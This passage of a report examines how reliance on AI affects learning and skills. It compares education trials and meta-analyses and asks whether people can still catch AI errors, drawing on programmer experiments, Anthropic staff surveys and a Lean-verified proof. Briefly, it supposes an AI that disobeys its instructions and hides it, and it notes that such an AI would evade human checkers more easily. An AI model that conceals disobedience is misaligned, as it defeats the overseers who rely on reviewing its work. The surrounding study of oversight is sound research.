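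Pilots have the same difficulty, because a flight with a working computer goes smoothly whether or not the pilot could have navigated without it.

### Skills that people can let go

Losing a skill is not always harmful. If the navigation computer were always available and always right, a pilot would have little use for the ability to navigate by radio beacon, and she could spend the practice time on something else. This argument depends on the tool doing the job better than the person and being available whenever she needs it.

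Colonoscopy only partly meets these conditions. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in many randomized trials, the doctors working without AI had also been exposed to it. If exposure makes them worse on their own, the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. The Veterans study largely avoids this problem because its control facilities had no devices, and it still found a gain of about 5 points. But finding more adenomas may not save lives. Many of the extra ones are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

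How often the tool is available matters as much as how good it is. Suppose AI adds 5 points to a doctor's detection rate when it is on, as in the Veterans facilities, and relying on it lowers her rate by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. If it is on half the time, her average rate falls by half a point. If it is on nine days out of ten, her average rises by 3.9 points. The two figures come from very different clinics, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a clinic should either have AI in every room or reconsider having it in only some.

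Cockpit automation is available on nearly every flight, but the FAA still considers manual flying proficiency necessary whatever equipment a plane has. Automation can fail or disengage in conditions it can't handle, and the pilot then needs to fly manually within seconds. A doctor whose detection program stops working can usually postpone the examination, so she has a better case for letting her unaided detection skills decline.

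The argument also applies only to people who already had the skill. According to Calafiore, the editorial published with the Veterans study warns that AI could be a crutch for trainees, hiding their weaknesses until they have to work without it. The programmers had the same problem, though one small study found the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed past records of six Polish doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better when working independently.

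## Which study designs can tell learning from its appearance

The trials so far have reached opposite results partly because the researchers measured different things. The table lists the main trials and the number of people in each one's main analysis. Each result compares people who had AI, or more help from it, with the control group.

| Learners | Number | Control group | Unaided test? | Delay before the test | Result with AI |
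|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford online programming students | 5,831 | Same course, no chatbot | No supervision, at home | None | 4 points fewer took the exam |
| Turkish students, mathematics | 839 | Textbook and notes | Yes | None | −0.19 SD with a general chatbot; about 0 with an AI tutor |
| Chess club players | 216 | Same app, no best-move button | Yes | None; some weeks | Improved 30%, against 64% |
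| Taipei students, Python | 770 | Same AI tutor, fixed order of problems | Yes | End of course | +0.15 SD |
| Harvard students, physics | 194 | Class with group work | Yes | None | +0.63 SD |
| English students, mathematics | 165 | Human tutor, or written hint | Yes | Next unit | 66% right, against 61% and 56% |
| GRE candidates | 2,383 | Unrelated videos, or human tutor | Yes | None | +6 points over videos; about equal to human tutors |
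| Middlebury students, new topic | 211 | Web search | Yes | None; 1 week | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
| Brazilian business students | 85 | Notes, books and web search | Yes | 45 days | −0.68 SD |
| American adults, fractions | 585 | Same problems alone | Yes | None | −0.19 SD |
| Adults writing cover letters | 2,238 | Practice alone, or none | Yes | None; 1 day | +0.38 SD; +0.41 SD |
| Tennessee students, remedial sessions | 18 schools | Usual sessions, often with other software | Yes | End of term | +0.06 SD |
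| Tennessee students, one lesson | Over 6,000 | Same website, no AI | Yes | About 1 week | +3 points, with a mastery rule |
| Maryland undergraduates | 2,379 | Similar courses, no chatbot | Partly (course grades) | End of term | −0.27 SD |
| Nigerian students, English | About 760 | No extra lessons | Yes | About 1 day | +0.24 SD |
| Sierra Leone students, mathematics | 1,423 | Ordinary lessons | Yes | Within days | +0.26 SD |
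| Programmers new to a library | 52 | Web search | Yes | Minutes | −0.74 SD |
| Patent lawyers | 91 | Same work, no generative AI | Yes | None | +0.32 SD |
| Polish doctors | 19 | Same doctors, before AI | Yes | Between days with AI | Found adenomas in 22%, against 28% |
| Boeing 747 pilots | 16 | None | Yes | None | 1 of 16 navigated without a significant error |

Almost every study in the table tested learners without help, but only four groups of researchers did so a week or more after the help ended. They found gains at Middlebury and in the one-lesson Tennessee experiment, and losses in Brazil and among the chess players.

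Differences in who controlled the help explain some of the pattern. The Turkish students with the general chatbot, the chess players, the Brazilian students, the adults doing fractions and the programmers could get a full answer whenever they asked, and all did worse than their control groups. But the Middlebury students and the lawyers could also get finished text on request, and they gained. When researchers set the tool to withhold answers, they found gains or no clear difference in test scores. These trials also differ in subject, participants' age and length, so the pattern is only suggestive.

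The control group matters just as much. The Nigerian control group got no extra lessons, while most Tennessee control classes had competing software. Use also varied, from about 15 percent of students with access in Maryland to whole classes in Sierra Leone.

### The error each feature prevents

Testing students without the AI tool keeps researchers from mistaking the tool's work for the student's. In Turkey, students with an AI tutor led by 36 points in practice but had no lead on the unaided exam. Someone also has to supervise the test, because people often use AI when told not to. In one pilot, a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

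A delayed test shows whether knowledge lasts, but researchers also need an immediate test. Without one, as in the Brazilian trial, they can't tell whether students who score lower forgot more or learned less in the first place.

A transfer task helps distinguish a skill from the memory of one answer. A student who factorised x² + 7x + 12 with a chatbot may just remember the result. If the test gives her x² − x − 20 among problems that need other methods, she has to recognise what kind of problem it is and work out the signs herself.

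Tests written by outsiders prevent a different mistake, which is counting a close match between the test and the tool as learning. The quizzes in the Georgia Tech psychology course probably had this problem. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized education trials that used standardized tests, in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. A gain of 0.3 SD on a test written for one lesson is a much weaker result than the same gain on a standardized test.

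Holding study time equal keeps researchers from mistaking more study for better study, but it hides any effect AI has on how long students choose to study. Suppose AI helps a student learn 20 percent more per hour, but she chooses to study 40 percent less. She learns 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 times as much as she would have alone. A trial with fixed hours would show a 20 percent gain, while a trial that let her stop when she liked would show a 28 percent loss. A school that wants to know how a chatbot will affect homework needs the second kind of trial, with study hours recorded.

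The control group should also practise, or the measured effect of AI will include the effect of practice. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an extreme case in which nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. The GRE trial has a milder version of this problem.

When researchers count everyone assigned to a tool, the results don't reflect only its most eager users, as they could have in the Stanford course. Researchers also have to check who drops out, because uneven dropout between groups can create a difference in scores without any learning. This was a risk in the Nigerian trial.

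Finally, researchers have to assign how people use AI as well as whether they have access to it, as in the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected. One of those experiments required students to take notes.

Assigning students to a condition doesn't determine what they do, however. A student can click through hints without thinking, or use a full solution to check her own work. Leaving more of the work to the student isn't always better, either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback that told students what to fix nearly tripled the odds that they revised their work, compared with feedback that only prompted reflection. Novices often did nothing with the reflective prompts.

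### How many people a trial needs

Even a well-designed trial can miss an effect if it is too small. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. If they assign people individually to two equal groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For an effect of 0.1 SD, the median in Contractor and Reyes's benchmark, n is about 1,570. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

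Assigning whole classes, as in the Turkish trial, raises the number of students needed much further, because classmates tend to have similar scores. The intra-class correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and each class has 25 students, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6. A class of 25 then gives about as much information as five or six students assigned individually.

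| Effect to detect | People per group, assigned individually | People per group, in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 7,200 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 1,800 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 800 |
| 0.78 SD | 26 | 120 |

The last row corresponds to the programming trial, which had 26 people in each group. If its assistant had really lowered scores by 0.2 SD, the trial would have produced a significant result only about one time in nine. This weakness is common. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a review of 56 studies, only 21 percent of which had enough participants to meet minimum requirements.

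A pre-test that explains half of the variation in final scores cuts the number of students a trial needs by about half. With such a pre-test, the second trial by Eedi and Google, with 1,525 students in four groups, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 SD between two groups if the researchers assigned students individually. That would be enough to detect an effect the size of the one in Taipei, but not the one in Tennessee.

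### Ten years of homework records

Few researchers can recruit thousands of students, but companies already hold millions of student records. Rismanchian and colleagues used records from the mathematics platform ALEKS for a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control affects some cases and not others. The release of ChatGPT made word problems easy to hand over to AI but had much less effect on graphing problems. If both had been following similar trends before the release, a gap that opened afterward would probably be due to AI.

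Over eleven quarters, the time students spent practising word problems fell relative to graphing problems, by 27 percent among college students and 31 percent among high-school students. The fall was 9 percent in middle school, and there was no detectable change in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. In 12.2 million response times from a college placement test, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised, which makes it unlikely that they had simply become quicker at them.

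The evidence on learning comes from a much smaller set of records. Students often take the placement test, practise on the platform, and then take the test again. The test chooses about one question in thirty at random instead of adapting it to the student. The researchers used only these questions, which left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graphing problems (interval 2 to 44 percent, p = 0.037).

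If students used to get 80 percent of the word problems right, their odds of a right answer were 4 to 1. A 25 percent cut makes the odds 3 to 1, or 75 percent right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the same result as a fall from 80 to about 60 percent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 percent, so the smaller drop is the better estimate.

The same method gave the opposite result in unsupervised tests, where the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent. An analyst with only those scores would have concluded that students were learning much more.

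Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain results that reverse with supervision, but two separate changes could also produce them. If students' reading had worsened, they would do worse on supervised word problems, which take more reading than graphs, while cheating with AI could still raise their unsupervised scores. Supervised results for the two kinds of problem followed similar trends before ChatGPT, so the decline in reading would have had to begin at about the time ChatGPT appeared. That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

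The researchers also could not follow individual students from chatbot use to a later test, and the practice times and test answers come from different groups of people. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The records are strong evidence that students changed how they practise, and moderate evidence that they learned less as a result.

### Usage records without a test

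AI companies hold even larger records, but these usually show only what people did with AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Aysa Fan of the University of Illinois calls this the stock–formation gap. "Stock" means the skills people already have, and "formation" means building new ones. A company can see a lawyer write a contract with its chatbot, but it can't see whether a trainee who does the same could later write one alone.

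The available records also lean towards people whose skills are already formed. Aysa Fan matched usage data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on millions of conversations, with education requirements for 670 American occupations. Average measured exposure to AI was 12 to 13 percent in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and under 1 percent in those that need little preparation. Because the comparison is between occupations, it can't show which users were still learning. A separate Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations put nearly half in a category where the student gives an instruction and takes the output, but it included no test scores.

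The proposed study would ask students for permission to link their chatbot conversations to supervised tests on the same topics, including delayed tests and new kinds of problem. Software would classify each exchange by who planned, produced, checked and corrected the work, and people would check a sample of the classifications. An earlier attempt with 181 university students showed why the tests must match the topics. The students scored much higher on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap in scores could not be attributed to AI.

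Linked records would show how people learn in ordinary use, over much longer periods than a laboratory session. But students who hand their work to AI may differ from those who don't in ways no pre-test captures, and students who agree to share their conversations may also be unusual. Aysa Fan accepts that linked records can't establish causes and proposes a randomized experiment alongside them. It would compare four uses of AI, which are giving answers, giving hints, responding to a student's attempt and evaluating an attempt. The plan assumes effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD and thousands of participants.

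### What the meta-analyses added together

The other way to reach large numbers is to pool small studies. Barshay counts 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all reporting substantial benefits. Two of the best known are about ChatGPT. One is the analysis with the 0.7 SD average. The other, Wang and Fan (2025), covers 51 studies and estimates an effect of 0.87 SD on learning performance.

In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked whether the ChatGPT and control groups in the studies behind both figures had the same teaching methods, the same practice with the kind of test used, and the same study time. Many studies changed the teaching along with the tool, and many did not report enough to tell whether the groups matched. Both problems were common among the comparisons that favoured ChatGPT.

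Mixing assisted and unaided tests inflates the averages further, as it probably did for the 0.7 SD figure. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of test for programming courses. Across ten studies with 1,069 students, the average effect on exam performance was 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47.

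| Exam | Average effect (SD) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Students could use AI | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Students could not use AI | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The 0.76 SD is close to the headline figure for ChatGPT in general. Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the exam and only four were randomized experiments, so the exact numbers are shaky. Still, whether students could use AI in the exam was the only study feature that explained much of the variation in results. The language taught, the students' level and the course length explained none of it.

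The journal retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on April 22, 2026, nearly a year after publishing it. According to Lawson and colleagues, the editors had found discrepancies that reduced their confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. A critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, had listed many errors in how Wang and Fan copied data from the original studies. By then hundreds of other papers had cited the result, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post by the education researcher Ben Williamson.

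Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, then audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses. Barshay reports that he found impossible statistics and made-up references, and that some of the pooled studies did not measure learning. In one, students who chatted with a bot reported feeling less anxious. The 14 meta-analyses have more than 3,000 citations in total, but O'Neill concluded that none gave a valid basis for its claims.

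O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education asked for research on its benefits. Such calls contribute to publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. Suppose ten small trials of a useless tool give results scattered around zero, and journals publish only the three most positive. Even a careful meta-analysis of those three will show a benefit.

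František Bartoš and his co-authors estimated the size of this bias in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pools 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. After correction, the average effect was 0.20 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. That is close to the 0.19 SD that Contractor and Reyes found in 14 experiments with unaided tests. But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, so the average is of very little use for predicting the effect of any particular tool.

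Some researchers, including Maier and colleagues, find no sign of publication bias in narrower sets of studies. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) keep a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated as new studies appear. The first version, in January 2026, found an average effect of 0.31 SD across 15 studies. By September the average was 0.57 SD, with no evidence of publication bias, according to Stanford SCALE, a research centre that catalogues such studies. Because the average nearly doubled in eight months, it is not a stable basis for policy.

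In *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?*, Pedro (2026) discusses a new meta-analysis of 48 studies with 5,196 learners, which found a large average gain of 0.76 SD, and warns about the quality of the studies. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to averaging all uses of AI. She told Barshay that it is like asking whether mathematics education works, when the answer depends on how it is taught. Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* listed 172 entries under randomized trials in December 2026, but few combine the features needed to distinguish learning from its appearance.

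### A trial that would answer the question

One trial could combine them. It would cover ninth-grade mathematics, because current models rarely get it wrong and the Turkish and Tennessee results give something to compare with. All students would practise the same problems on the same website for the same two lessons a week, and see a worked solution after each attempt. The researchers would randomly assign each student to one of four groups:

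- practice with no AI;
- practice with a general chatbot that gives full answers on request;
- practice with an AI tutor that gives hints on request but withholds answers;
- practice with an AI tutor that responds only after the student has made an attempt.

All three AI tools would run on the same model and, unlike the two in the Turkish trial, have the same correct solutions.

An outside organisation would write and mark the tests, which students would take on paper under supervision. Each would include problems like those in practice, new problems in mixed order, and finished solutions in which the student has to find the mistake. The schedule could be:

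| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Pre-test, then random assignment |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Practice in the four groups |
| First week of April 2028 | First unaided test |
| Mid-May 2028 | Second unaided test, after six weeks without the tools in lessons |
| September 2028 | Third unaided test, after the summer |

Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 students per group, or 785 if a pre-test explains half of the variation in scores. The trial would compare each of three AI groups with the group without AI, and guarding against a chance result in any of these comparisons raises the number by about a third. If a fifth of the students miss the last test, the trial has to start with about 5,200 students, or some 210 classes. That is fewer than took part in the one-lesson Tennessee experiment. The main analysis would include every student who took the test,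 whether or not they had used their tool, and the researchers would have to check that similar students were missing from each group.

If the researchers assign students individually, a student with the chatbot could show answers to the one beside her, which would shrink the differences between groups. Assigning whole classes would prevent this but would take roughly four times as many students. They would also have to decide whether the unaided tests count towards grades. If the tests count, the results will apply to students with a reason to learn, who may be the least likely to let a chatbot do the work. Telling half the schools that the tests count and half that they don't would help show how much grading affects the results, though the trial would be too small to measure this precisely.

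The researchers could not stop students in any group from using ChatGPT at home, so the trial would measure what AI adds to lessons for students who already have it elsewhere. The results would arrive in late 2028, when the model tested would be more than a year old. Comparing AI that gives answers with AI that withholds them should stay useful longer than testing one product, because newer models will still have to do one or the other.

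## Whether people who rely on AI can still check its work

A student who has to find the mistake in a finished solution is practising something that many people now do at work, when they check what an AI system has produced. People who worry that this ability will fade usually reason in five steps:

1. AI systems make mistakes and sometimes act against their instructions.
2. A person has to notice when this happens.
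3. Noticing takes skill in the work itself.
4. People gain and keep that skill by doing the work.
5. AI now does much of that work.

If every step holds, people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to catch its errors. Few people dispute the first step. The second is mostly an assumption, because software can do some of the noticing. The third has some support from small experiments. Studies of programmers and pilots support the fourth, while studies of doctors are mixed. The fifth is plainly true in programming. The argument also assumes that the practice AI takes away is the kind that teaches people to catch errors, but someone who reviews AI-written code all day may get better at reviewing it.

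### Bainbridge's argument about automated plants

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the original argument about industrial plants. Operators of an automated plant still have to watch the controls and take over if something goes wrong. But their manual skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner, even though an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

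Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

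Bainbridge drew on other researchers' studies of operators and did not test the whole argument herself. Some of her argument applies poorly to chatbots. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a programmer can usually spend an hour on AI-written code and run it as often as she likes. But she still has to know what the code should do, so Bainbridge's point about knowledge applies to her as much as to the operator.

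### What Anthropic's engineers report

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Some described what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising its AI, Claude, takes the same coding skills that may fade from using it. One engineer was less concerned about losing the skills than about "the oversight and supervision problem". Another called a solution from Claude "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

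More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work. But usage records show that people have been stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of messages people sent fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Others at the company were not worried. One said that lost skills "could come back if they ever needed to", and another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was. The study collected opinions and did not test anyone's skills. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents work for the company that sells the tool. The study is good evidence that some experienced engineers feel they are losing skills, but it can't show whether they now miss more errors.

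### Whether skill helps people catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having 36 programmers use an AI agent to write short Python functions. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A programmer could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

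The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Self-rated beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the third step of the argument, but only six of the programmers were beginners and seven were advanced. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, and with 36 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

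The researchers also traced how far each person's checking got. Their counts account for all 43 defects that people failed to fix.

| What the programmer did | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a particular fault, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
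| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of these cases, the programmer never tested for any particular fault. Most had taken some extra step, but much like operators who fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, used a less clear-cut task. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated. An agent working alone tends to make up the missing information. It might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, then train the model on hours and meetings. The model looks about 90 percent accurate or better, but only because it has learned the rule the agent used to create the labels.

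Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 produced a circular one. Two of the eight participants with the most data-science expertise realised that their model was circular, and none of the others did. On questions about what they had built, these eight averaged 51 percent and the others 22 percent. The gap was 0.86 SD, but with so few participants, a rough 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to 1.8 SD.

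Expertise did not help participants who didn't apply it to the task. Three of the eight experts scored zero on the questions, including one who had handed the work to three AI subagents and run out of time to review it. Participants who understood their work well finished only 30 percent of the task on average, compared with 76 percent for the rest. The time limit forced a choice between finishing the task and understanding the work. People would not always face that choice, since the original task allowed several days, but many do work to deadlines.

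Experts can miss many errors even when their only task is to check an AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of these errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

All these experiments concern ordinary mistakes. An AI that disobeyed its instructions and hid it would probably be harder to catch, so the results may overstate how well people could check such an AI.

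### Supervisors who don't know what they are missing

People who know they can't check an AI's work can ask for help, but many don't realize they can't. When the programmers in the Python experiment left a silent defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their work afterward (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better.

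*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes two ways AI may cause such overconfidence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed. In the law-test experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, using AI removed the usual pattern in which the weakest performers overrate themselves most.

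People may also underestimate how much they rely on AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 percent. On the easy versions, the figures were 20 and 38 percent, and the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. Someone who thinks she still does most easy work herself will not see a need to practise it.

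*Designing Against Deskilling*, however, tested whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and found no significant difference between the group without AI and the group with ordinary AI. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 75 percent of the time in the group without AI and 70 percent in the group with ordinary AI. These people were judging their own unaided answers, which may be easier than judging an AI's.

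Asking people how carefully they checked may work better than asking how confident they are. In the Python experiment, sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. The rating was useful only for comparing the same person's checks, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

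### A proof that nobody had to read

In formal mathematics, software already does most of the checking. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he worked on with Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for such proofs. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

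The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists checks he ran with Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, which apply fixed logical rules.

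People still had to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can be wrong. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

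Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, but a slip can also make a statement too easy to prove. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no n would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was fairly easy to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other statements need much more human checking. According to the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Also according to the post, OpenAI released 290 AI-generated papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not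 even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Trusting the verification may be enough for a bridge designer who needs the theorem, but it is not enough for a student who is supposed to learn number theory.

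### Tests, and AI that checks AI

The proof shows that a small amount of expert judgement can be used to check a lot of work when someone can state exactly what counts as correct. Most work has no such statement, so programmers use automatic tests, but a test covers only what its author thought of. Every silent defect in the Python experiment had passed the automatic checks, and one programmer explained that when both his own tests and the checks passed, he "assumed the solution was correct."

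A second AI system can also look for errors that tests miss. Ma and colleagues used one to help grade their participants' work. It proposed 160 scores, and two human experts corrected 15 of them. Most of the corrections concerned the validity of the model, where the grader sometimes missed the most important error, the circular reasoning that the task was designed to produce. The grader may have made more mistakes than the experts corrected, since they saw its scores before making their own judgements.

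Asking the same agent to check its own work is even weaker, unless the person knows what to ask it to look for. It is also hard to help people judge the work themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of ways to support human judges, concludes that useful help is hard to give when people can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

AI checkers will probably improve, and people are also far from perfect at checking. If an AI checker catches more errors than the available people, using it makes sense even if those people's skills fade as a result. But someone has to measure how many errors it misses, and for work without a formal standard, that requires people who can recognise the errors.

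### Whether a few experts are enough

Not everyone who uses AI needs to be able to check its work. A company could keep a few highly trained reviewers and let everyone else rely on them, just as a few experts vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for everyone who will use the result.

Whether this works elsewhere depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In the Python experiment, participants fixed the defect in the easiest task 75 percent of the time and the one in the hardest task 8 percent of the time. If three such people reviewed the same code independently, the chance that at least one would fix the defect would be 98 percent for the easiest task (1 − 0.25³) and 22 percent for the hardest (1 − 0.92³). Extra reviewers add little when nearly everyone misses the same error, so a few reviewers would have to be much better than these participants. They would also need time. The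 programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, and each task involved only a single short function.

These experts also have to be trained. One senior engineer at Anthropic said he would worry more about his skills if he were early in his career, because he had learned to recognise a good answer by programming "the hard way". Another was sad that junior colleagues asked him fewer questions, but said they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) warns that AI could remove the early stages of apprenticeship and so reduce the long-term supply of senior engineers.

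The idea that relying on AI will leave too few experts able to check its work is still mostly conjecture. In the Trio trial, programmers new to a library learned less with AI, especially about debugging, but the trial lasted about an hour. Nobody has followed beginners with and without AI for the years it takes to become an expert. A shortage of experts would also appear slowly. If 4 percent of a profession's experts retired each year and no juniors replaced them, 82 percent would remain after five years and 66 percent after ten. For most of that time, the remaining experts, who learned without AI, would keep catching errors, and an employer might see no problem.

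### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Some Anthropic engineers do something similar, occasionally solving a problem themselves even when they know Claude could do it. Aviation regulators encourage manual flying for the same reason. But there is little evidence that such practice preserves the ability to catch errors. The engineers reported only that it helps them stay sharp, and no trial seems to have compared people who regularly work without AI with people who never do.

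The evidence is slightly better for practising the checking itself. Halfway through the Python experiment, the researchers showed the programmers how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. More of their checks targeted a real risk, and they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it, though they did not check more often. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so familiarity with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. Both rounds took place in one session, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted.

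An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though only six people were in that second situation. Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. That is a reason for companies not to plant errors in their AI's output to keep reviewers alert. Planted errors are easier to justify in training, where everyone knows to expect them.

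Regular practice without AI would reduce output only slightly. The surveyed Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them 50 percent more productive. If an engineer with that gain spent a tenth of her time working without it, her output would be 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45 times what it was before AI, instead of 1.5 times, a loss of about 3 percent. However productive AI made her, the loss could not exceed 10 percent. Whether the practice is worth that loss depends on how many more errors she would catch, which nobody has measured.
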